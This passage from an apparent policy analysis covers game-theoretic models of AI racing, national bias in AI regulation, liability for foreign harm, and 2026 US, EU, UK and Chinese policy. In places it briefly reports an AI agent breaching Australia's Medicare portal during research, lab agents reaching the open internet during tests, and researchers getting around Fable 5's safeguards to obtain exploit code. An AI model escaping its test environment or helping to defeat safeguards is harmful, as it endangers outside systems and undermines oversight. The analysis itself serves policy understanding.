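A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, and a state that races has a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys. Median forecasts of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers in a large survey saw at least a 10% chance of disasters of this size.

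#### The payoff formula

A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C],

where s is its own safety level and r is its rival's. The first bracket is the value of winning: a safe win is worth 1, and lost control costs C. The second is the value of losing to a rival whose own precautions may fail.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). At parity, this raises its chance of winning from 50% to 68% if σ is 0.2, and to 82% if σ is 0.1.

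The next table shows one state's payoffs at parity, in hundredths of a safe win, for W = 1 and σ = 0.2.

| C | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 53 | 27 | 35 |
| 1 | 50 | 48 | 22 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 50 | 27 | 2 | −2.5 |

At C = 0.5 the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether its rival pauses (53 against 50) or races (35 against 27), although both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. At C = 1 a state does better by matching its rival's choice. At C = 3 it does better by pausing in either case.

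#### The thresholds

Setting the payoffs from pausing and racing equal gives the lowest C at which a state should pause. If its rival pauses, the threshold is

C = (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1.

If its rival races, the threshold is

C = (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1.

In both, q is the rival's chance of winning when the two make the same choice. At parity q is one half, which gives these results:

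| W | σ | Lowest C for pausing alongside a rival | Lowest C for pausing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 1.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

If the winner takes everything, C = 0.76 means that losing control is worse than defeat by about three quarters of the gap between victory and defeat. Many people would put C higher. Pausing alone requires nearly three times as much fear of losing control when σ is 0.2, and more than five times as much when σ is 0.1, because the racing rival is then much more likely to win.

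Figures from the previous section give a rough idea of how large C could be. At the official value of a statistical life, the deaths of all Americans would cost about $4,800 trillion. If a safe win were worth ten years of US GDP, or $310 trillion, C would be about 15, above every threshold in the table. But the official value applies to small risks, and a 15% risk isn't small, so the exact value of C deserves little weight.

 

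Still, a government that accepted the 15% figure and believed the harm would be extinction should pause even if no other state does. One that races anyway probably doubts the figure, expects something milder than extinction, or isn't weighing the interests of its whole population.

#### The four outcomes

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible situations into four "worlds":

- **Safe harmony:** both states pause. At parity, with W = 1 and σ = 0.2, this happens whenever C is above 2.17.
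- **Trust:** each state pauses if it expects the other to, and otherwise races. At parity this covers values of C from 0.76 to 2.17. It has the same structure as the weakest-link case in the two-country example.
- **Subversion:** the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.
- **Preemption:** both race. At parity this happens when C is below 0.76, and it includes the prisoner's dilemma.

Subversion requires a capability gap. Suppose the gap is 0.2, with W = 1 and σ = 0.2 as before. The frontrunner wins 73% of the time if both make the same choice, so it gains little by racing and pauses once C exceeds about 0.70. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 27% to 44% by racing against a paused frontrunner, so it races until C reaches about 1.57. Between those values, the frontrunner's restraint lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 7%, but can't eliminate it because the laggard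 is still racing.

The trust outcome disappears at this gap. With σ at 0.2, it exists only if the gap is below about 0.12, so diplomacy that only reassures each side would help near-equals more than a clear leader and follower. To hold back, the follower in a subversion world needs a smaller prize for winning or a greater fear of catastrophe, rather than reassurance.

#### Delay and third countries

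In this model, the two states' combined payoff is always highest when both pause. The winner then gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, for a total of 2 − W. If both race, the total is 0.85 × (2 − W) − 0.3C, which is smaller for any C. If only one races, the total falls between those two totals.

This follows from assuming that after a pause one state still builds ASI, the prize is just as large, and control never fails. In reality, a pause delays any good the technology would do. If a joint pause cut the value of the prize by 10%, the threshold for pausing alongside a rival would rise from 0.76 to about 1.25. The joint advantage of pausing is harder to overturn. At C = 1, the two states together would do better by racing only if delay destroyed more than 45% of the prize.

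The 15% risk affects the thresholds even more. If racing brought the same gain in speed but only a 5% risk, the threshold would be about 4.3 for pausing alongside a rival and about 9.6 for pausing alone.

Losses in third countries never enter the formula. Suppose C is 0.5 for each of the two states, and an uncontrolled ASI would cost the rest of the world 10 on the same scale. Both states race, exactly as they would if the rest of the world were uninhabited. If each gave foreign losses a weight of just 3%, C would in effect rise to 0.8, enough for a joint pause to hold. (This leaves out whatever foreigners would gain from a safe ASI.)

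Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of lost control is rising. They point to a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit, and the founding of government AI safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but none of them measures that cost, and a government can found a safety institute while still racing to develop AI.

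### When rivals can respond to each other

Real competitors can change their decisions over time. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They wrote the paper after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slowing frontier development so that safety work could catch up.

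Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no risk while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the level that safety knowledge has reached. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's.

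Here delay has a price, because a firm that slows down gives up growth. Whether restraint is an equilibrium depends on how that growth compares with λ, a summary measure of the risk from racing:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not. (Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety does.)
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
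- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra growth each firm gets when both race. The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 0.9 instead of 0.5, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm then gives up much less growth by keeping pace with safety.

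In the middle range, the result depends on what each side expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with λ = 0.9 in which one firm starts slightly ahead. If the leader expects its rival to pace after catching up, it does best to slow down. If it expects the rival to race forever, it earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down, and this 1.5% difference is enough to keep both firms racing.

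Restraint may not start at once. In the pacing equilibrium, a follower always races to catch up. A leader already above the safety level may race a little further, then stop until either safety or its rival catches up. If safety is too far behind, the leader never stops, because it would lose too much by waiting.

#### Why hidden progress matters

Firms can sustain pacing if each paces as long as the other does and threatens to race forever once the other stops. An agreement backed by such a threat can be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it given how the others would respond if it left.

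The threat works only if a firm notices soon enough that its rival is racing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. At high risk, firms can sustain pacing however long the lag is. At low risk, they can't sustain it if there is any lag, and at intermediate risk they can do so only up to a maximum lag. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk of 0.9, their formulas give a maximum of about 0.6 units of time. In that time, a firm racing in secret could raise its later profit by about 84% compared with pacing.

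An outside evaluator who sees internal models would shorten the lag, so verification could make restraint profitable as well as detect cheating.

### RAND's model and its critics

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper for the US research organisation RAND, uses a simpler model. Two identical countries each choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. That country gets a benefit of A and the other gets B, both greater than zero.

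If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of acceleration, both countries tend to accelerate, even when both would be better off changing course together. If the perceived risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Roussel and colleagues also find that greater perceived risk favors restraint. But the basic RAND model treats the countries as identical, so it can't produce subversion, in which the leader stops and the follower doesn't.

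Abraham and colleagues also examine a race that unfolds over time. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds accumulating existential and systemic risks and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of AGI.

Two other works dispute that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as supporters of racing assume, then a race also raises the risk of war between great powers, loss of control, and damage to liberal democracy. This usefully corrects Roussel and colleagues, who treat W and C as independent. If a bigger prize also makes war more likely, a higher W is also a reason for restraint.

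Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that supporters may overestimate the gains from racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The second point is strong against the models in which states choose once and simultaneously, because there a decision to race can't provoke anyone. (Dung is also one of Roussel's co-authors, so their agreement isn't independent support.)

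#### A model in which fear makes no difference

Contrary to most of this work, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that players race however large the shared catastrophe is, and deploy as if the risk didn't exist.

The disagreement is about whether a state's own restraint lowers the risk it faces. In the Roussel model, at parity with σ = 0.2, a state facing a racing rival has a 15% risk of catastrophe if it races too and about 10% if it pauses, because it might still win safely. If C, the harm from a catastrophe, is large enough, that reduction justifies pausing. But Roussel and colleagues note that their model leaves out the possibility that the loser carries on and later builds its own unsafe system. If that made the risk 15% either way, C would cancel out of the comparison, and no catastrophe would be bad enough to make the state pause alone.

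A joint pause could still work, because it would remove the risk that neither state can remove alone. So the belief that a rival will go ahead regardless is a much better argument against pausing alone than against agreeing to pause together.

### The experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company:

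1. In every round, both players chose Safe, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe, which advanced them 1.5 steps.
2. Unsafe also paid more at once. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
3. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.
4. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.
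5. A winner could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time at 10%, and 56% at both 60% and 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

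The rules may explain part of this. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback.

The strongest pattern was imitation. A participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just done so. The effect in the paper's title was much weaker. Among players who had both just chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect of being further behind was in the opposite direction. Both the imitation pattern and the title effect came from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their predictions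 had failed.

The experiment is also limited because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Nobody had to decide whether to endanger a rival or a bystander, which is the choice that matters most for spillovers. The results provide modest evidence that people copy a competitor's haste, but little evidence of how governments would treat a shared catastrophe.

### Which results survive a change of assumptions

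A state generally needs less fear to pause alongside a rival than to pause alone. This holds throughout Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the cutoff for a joint pause is always below the cutoff for pausing alone. In the Roussel model, it holds at parity unless σ exceeds about 0.9, where racing hardly improves a state's chances of winning. A government's refusal to stop first is therefore weak evidence that it would reject a joint pause.

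Reducing rivalry may not always encourage restraint. Lower enmity helps in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and a smaller winner's advantage helps in Roussel's. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, with constant risk and no hidden work, the lower cutoff falls as β rises, because the more each firm's progress hurts the other, the less the two gain by racing together. This makes pacing easier to sustain. Sharing the benefits of AI could therefore make a state less afraid of losing, but it could also make a joint race more attractive.

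Knowing a rival's capability raises the risk in the 2013 model, where teams choose only once, but supports restraint in the 2026 model, where firms can respond to a rival's move. Governments can also respond to each other, so the 2026 model is the better guide when an agreement already exists. Without an agreement, learning that a rival is close behind could still encourage a government to rush.

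There is less evidence on larger groups. Roussel and colleagues expect additional players to narrow the conditions under which a moratorium is possible, which is consistent with most of the 2013 results. But neither they nor Fudenberg and Koh model more than two players.

Restraint does not make both competitors better off when delay is expensive and the risk is low. Below Fudenberg and Koh's lower cutoff, two evenly matched firms each earn more if both race than if both pace, so neither has a reason to want an agreement. People elsewhere may still bear much of the risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms took any of society's losses into account, but in this range profit gives firms no reason to do so.

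## Why do governments favour domestic outcomes?

Governments favour domestic outcomes mainly because the people who can reward or punish them live within their borders. The profits, jobs and taxes from frontier AI go largely to the countries that host the labs. Many of the people whom an accident could hurt live elsewhere, can't vote in those countries and would struggle to win damages there. Rivalry between states strengthens this preference because it makes a lead in AI valuable in itself.

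Putting domestic outcomes first can also lead a government to impose strict rules. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from Anthropic's two most capable models, even though this disrupted an American company and its American customers.

### Profits, taxes and jobs

A politician who promotes AI has to convince voters that it will improve their own lives, and taxpayers want the AI they fund to benefit their own country. Aaronson (2024), in *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects*, describes these pressures and notes that more than a third of the world's countries have funded strategies for AI development. These strategies can also help foreigners, but some governments hold back AI development elsewhere, whether or not they mean to. Aaronson calls this "AI nationalism". Her examples include bans on selling the fastest chips to China, and Chinese and Russian demands that foreign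 suppliers reveal their source code.

What a government wants depends partly on where the labs are. If all the labs in the two-country example are in A, A prefers no rule and B wants A to adopt one. Real governments fit this pattern only loosely. The United States, which hosts most of the leading labs, resists strict rules, and the EU, which hosts few, has the broadest law. But China has many AI rules despite having the second-largest industry, and Britain has no frontier law despite having a much smaller one.

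Domestic interests also differ from domestic opinion. About 8 in 10 Americans worry about the security threats from unchecked AI growth, and large majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans want more regulation, according to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). These majorities probably haven't produced a strict federal law partly because it would cost a few companies a great deal, giving each a strong reason to lobby, but would protect each voter only slightly.

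### Security rivalry

A government that sees AI as a contest cares about its lead over other countries as well as its own progress. President Trump wrote on 21 September 2026 that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", and Aaronson quotes a similar remark by Vladimir Putin from 2017.

On this view, a government counts a rival's gain as a loss. Suppose A's government subtracts half of whatever B gains. In the two-country example, A's rule helps B by 6, so A's government would count a net loss of 7 instead of 4. This is worse for people in B than if A ignored their interests, because it gives A a reason to avoid protecting them.

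The labs encourage this view to some extent. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their products in China and say the United States has a national security imperative to protect its lead. Both also call for cooperation with China on safety. Protecting the lead suits their commercial interests, but that doesn't make the security argument wrong.

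Rivalry can't fully explain why governments favour domestic outcomes, because most foreigners live in countries that aren't competing for the lead in AI. A government that ignores harm to Kenyans is probably thinking about its own voters rather than Kenya's AI capabilities.

### How companies can respond to a rule

Companies can also make a strict rule costly for the government that adopts it. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game with up to four moves:

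1. The government decides whether to regulate. It may decline because it thinks the harm is small, because enforcement would cost too much, or because companies have captured it.
2. Companies comply with the rule or evade it.
3. If they evade it, the government tolerates this or steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home.
4. Companies may leave the market, as Google did in China rather than comply with its censorship laws.

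The game can therefore end with no rule, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal. Lancieri and colleagues give no figures, but an invented example shows why market size matters. Complying costs a lab $100 million a year, and the fine for evasion is $600 million. The table shows the lab's yearly profit from each choice, in millions of dollars.

| Market | Chance of a fine | Comply | Evade | Leave | Lab's best choice |
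|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, worth 500 | 10% | 400 | 440 | 0 | Evade |
| Large, worth 500 | 30% | 400 | 320 | 0 | Comply |
| Small, worth 80 | 10% | −20 | 20 | 0 | Evade |
| Small, worth 80 | 30% | −20 | −100 | 0 | Leave |

The large country gets compliance by tripling the chance of a fine, but the small country loses the product if it does the same. Its government can foresee this, so it may tolerate evasion or not regulate at all.

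Now suppose the lab already complies with the same rule in the large country, and extending its safeguards to the small one costs only $10 million. Complying there brings in $70 million, more than evading the rule or leaving the country would at either level of enforcement. So a small country does much better by copying a large market's rule than by writing its own. This is one way the Brussels Effect can help people outside Europe.

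A company's threat to leave affects its host country differently from a country that only buys its products. A lab that moves its offices out of California takes jobs and taxes with it but can keep its Californian customers, while a lab that stops selling in Europe loses its revenue there. Rules that apply to everyone who sells in a market are therefore harder to escape than rules that apply only to companies based there. Moving to Texas, for example, wouldn't by itself free a lab from SB 53.

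Companies can also threaten to leave a market more easily than they can leave it. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, but OpenAI still operates there. Companies more often delay products than leave. Meta and Apple, for example, have postponed or avoided launching some AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty.

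Lancieri and colleagues write that withdrawal protects a country's citizens but means losing access to new technology. That is true of harm to a product's users, such as bad medical advice, but not of many of the spillovers in this field. Banning ChatGPT would not have protected Australia from the breach of its Medicare portal, because the agent that got in was running for OpenAI's own research.

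#### The game between countries

When many countries regulate at once, Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results: separate national regimes that tolerate some evasion, harmonised rules, one power's rules spreading worldwide, or a fragmented world in which companies must build a different product for each bloc. They expect something close to fragmentation, with countries insisting on their own rules for areas such as chips and training data, and cooperating where it benefits them. In the journal version, *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) also expects pressure for harmonisation within clubs of countries with similar interests.

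Some researchers consider a Brussels Effect unlikely in the short to medium term, although they note that Apple switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. The charger comparison may be too pessimistic for some AI rules and too optimistic for others. A dangerous-capability test that a lab runs once for Europe protects everyone who uses the same model, but if Europe requires labels on AI-generated pictures, the lab can add them for Europeans alone.

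### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. It doesn't require bribery, because a company can share what it saves from a weak rule by promising investment, jobs or a new data centre.

In the two-country example, suppose A's labs would bear the rule's whole cost of 10 and offer A a data centre worth 8 to drop it. The labs save 2. A gives up safety worth 6 and gets 8, so it also gains 2. Only B loses, because the rule would have spared it harm worth 6. If A had to count B's harm too, it would want at least 12, and the labs wouldn't offer more than 10. Ignoring harm to foreigners therefore makes even an honest regulator cheaper to buy off. A dishonest or careless one might accept a data centre worth only 3 in a minister's constituency, which would leave A's public worse off too.

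Lancieri and colleagues say that the French developer Mistral has partly succeeded in moving EU regulators towards its interests, and that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator to prevent enforcement of the EU's data protection law. The Irish case is close to the bargain above, because many American companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, while the people whose data they handle live all over the EU. But the charge of capture is too strong for recent years. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, after its European counterparts overruled its preference for no fine.

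In the United States, Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 rescinded Biden-era safety measures. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* attributes the whole case against regulation to powerful interests, namely companies that prefer freedom to accountability and politicians who prefer simple stories.

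A government may adopt a policy that suits an industry simply because it agrees with the companies, so the policy alone doesn't prove that the industry obtained it. Cases where the two disagree are more informative. The Trump administration put Anthropic on a supply chain blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) adds that a judge threw out the Pentagon's directive. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has generally favoured selling some of them to China, and Trump consults its chief executive, but US-led restrictions still keep the most advanced chips out of China. Capture probably explains part of American policy,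 but a fully captured government wouldn't have blacklisted Anthropic or kept the chip restrictions.

### Foreign victims in court

Liability could in principle make a developer take account of harm abroad without any help from its government. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, explains why this rarely works. Take the pensioner in Madrid whom a criminal in Manila defrauded with a Californian model. To recover her money from the developer, she must do four things:

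1. Find a court with jurisdiction over the developer.
2. Establish which country's law applies, and hope that it allows such a claim.
3. Prove that the model caused her loss, and that the developer is responsible for it as well as the criminal.
4. Collect the money, which may mean asking a Californian court to enforce a Spanish judgment.

If she had an even chance at each step, she would succeed one time in sixteen. A developer facing many such claims would expect to pay about $62,500 for every $1 million of harm, too little to justify many precautions. (These odds are invented, and for a pensioner with a small loss the legal fees alone would probably rule out a claim.)

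Tran gives the real example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim didn't go ahead, but the case was easy in one respect, because a single company had built and deployed the system. Tran also imagines a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company is probably liable, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

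The EU tried to make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume some of what a victim now has to prove, but the EU never adopted it. It did revise its general product liability law to cover software. Both measures were meant for people harmed in Europe and would have done little for someone harmed in Jakarta.

Other industries have handled cross-border damage better. Treaties on nuclear accidents make the plant's operator liable even when it wasn't at fault, and some add a common fund. Tran considers these principles useful for AI but doesn't propose an institution, because governments that see AI as an arms race are unlikely to agree on one. A fair objection to using public money this way is that taxpayers shouldn't have to insure a private technology that doesn't clearly provide a public good. Private insurers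 have begun to cover losses from chatbot errors, but these policies suit small, identifiable claims, not catastrophes.

Tran calls the paper conceptual, and it identifies obstacles to foreign claimants without counting how many have failed. The obstacles are still convincing, since even Australia, a rich country with good lawyers, got its answers about the Medicare breach from a parliamentary hearing rather than a court.

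### The American record

The Trump administration has consistently said that strict AI rules would help China. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* recounts that a December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, to prepare a single federal law to replace them.

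Trump went further in September 2026, after the summer's breaches and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. He said he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against the technology, according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). At the United Nations, he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI.

That speech rejects control by an international body but doesn't rule out controls that Washington applies itself, and mild ones soon followed. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit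 adds that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord could still help people abroad. If an auditor finds that a lab's agents can reach the open internet during tests, that finding protects an Australian agency as much as an American one, whatever the government's reason for wanting the audit. But a company that drops the audit would face no penalty under the accord.

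In November, Trump sounded more open to rules in his first major interview since Republican losses in the midterm elections (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026; Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). He didn't "mind guardrails" and would work with Democrats on them, but he opposed any that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). Lautier adds that Trump thought the Justice Department could manage the risk.

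The election doesn't explain all of Trump's shift. The White House accord came more than a month before it, so he had already moved some way from his mid-September position. He kept his condition about China, and none of these remarks concern harm to people in other countries. Lautier is more critical, saying that Trump objects to all guardrails except those that nobody has written yet.

### The suspension of June 2026

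Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and a small group of organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing used it to find and fix software weaknesses.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, says that the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own staff. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, Americans included. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the order, and calls it the first known use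 of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic says it then tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also says that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code.

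This account comes from a company defending its product. If it is right, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could get elsewhere, including from China. Even if Anthropic had been able to tell foreign users from American ones, the order would still have left the risk from Americans in place, since an American criminal could use the same technique as a foreign one.

The controls ended on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also rejects more harmless requests. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

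#### What officials said about it

Officials gave several reasons in public. In a post defending the order, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote "America First. Always." She also named "international partners and allies" among those whose security mattered, although the order cut them off too. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, he said his office had worked to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

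Fortune (2026) describes Lutnick as wanting Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The longer quotation in Axios is about alignment "across the US Government", which sounds more like agreement between departments, so the quotation is weaker evidence of a domestic-first motive than Fortune's version suggests.

#### Who abroad gets protective tools

The order in which users regained access reveals more than the slogans do. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the defensive tool, to American organisations that run and protect critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at around 100. Four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners at home and abroad. An update of 1 July reports that access to both models is restored, but not whether this included every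 foreign partner.

Four days is a short wait, though it would matter more during an attack. When an American organisation finds a flaw in widely used software, everyone benefits once the supplier repairs it. But it won't look for flaws in a system that only Australia uses, such as the Medicare portal, so a foreign hospital or ministry with its own software needs the tool itself.

Axios reports that OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers because the US government had asked it to.

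Some caution about Mythos 5 is reasonable, since a tool that finds weaknesses can help attackers as well as defenders, and every extra user increases the risk of misuse. American officials can also vet an American power company more easily than a Brazilian one. These are reasons to vet users, but a foreign organisation that passes the same checks shouldn't have to wait because of its nationality.

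Foreign governments had some access before the launch. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards. After the controls ended, Anthropic promised US officials earlier access to new models, advance copies of its reports on misuse, and computing power for joint research. Anthropic did not mention foreign governments in these promises, although it hopes the promises will become a template for global coordination.

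Other countries now know that the US government can switch off an American model overnight. That gives them a reason to build their own models or use Chinese ones, which increases the likelihood of the fragmentation that Lancieri and colleagues expect.

### Europe and Britain

The EU postponed part of its AI Act just before it was due to take effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July note in the National Law Review. It delayed the duties for high-risk systems in sensitive uses such as hiring by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028.

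When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed to comply with weren't ready, and that several member states had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the law. It also wanted to reduce the burden on European companies and make them more competitive. The practical problems would matter even to a government that cared equally about people in every country, but the competitiveness aim is openly domestic.

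The delay is weak evidence that Europe is neglecting harm abroad, because the postponed duties mostly protect people in Europe, and the separate duties for general-purpose models stayed in place. The omnibus also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The Act's scope is better evidence. Its bans cover systems that companies sell or use in the Union, so a European company can apparently sell a system abroad that it couldn't sell at home.

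Britain has no frontier AI law. The governing Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

Any explanation for the missing bill is partly guesswork. The Guardian reported in February 2025, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers had delayed it to align with the Trump administration. Another possible reason, based on the regulatory game, is that a mid-sized market has little power to make American labs comply. Britain does spend public money on testing foreign models, though, and other countries benefit when a lab fixes flaws that British testers find.

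### China

China regulates AI, contrary to Trump's claim that it "has no guardrails". The Conversation dates the country's first major AI regulations to 2021. *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents*, in the South China Morning Post, reports that further rules on chatbots that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026.

Chinese rules also put domestic outcomes first. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a company that serves only users outside the mainland. Officials also describe the danger largely as one to the Chinese state. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, warned of cyberattacks and threats to political and ideological security, and singled out Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

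It is less clear whether China has refused to slow down. Sacks says China has "already rejected" the idea. The foreign ministry's reply to Amodei's essay condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". But the essay also called for the United States to hold China back and keep limiting chip sales, so the ministry had reason to object whatever it thought of a slowdown. An account linked to Chinese state media instead posted that the United States must first show its safety rules work on its own companies.

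At the UN Security Council on 23 September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a consensus-based global framework for AI. Such calls cost little while no text is on the table. They are consistent with real concern and with a wish to look more responsible than Washington. (The talks between the two governments belong with the international agreements below.)

### Stated and inferred motives

A public statement shows how an official wants to justify a decision, but doesn't prove why they made it. The table therefore separates the reasons governments have given from motives others might infer.

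| Decision | Reason given | Possible further motive | Difficulty with the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US resistance to strict rules | China would take the lead | Favouring AI companies | The government has also acted against Anthropic and limited Nvidia's sales |
| US order of June 2026 | National security | Keeping a useful tool for Americans, or a continuation of the dispute with Anthropic | Relations had been improving, and Americans lost access too |
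| EU delay of high-risk duties | Late standards, burden on companies | Pressure from industry or Washington | The standards really were late |
| Chinese support for global rules | AI threatens every country | Slowing American labs, winning influence | China also regulates its own companies |

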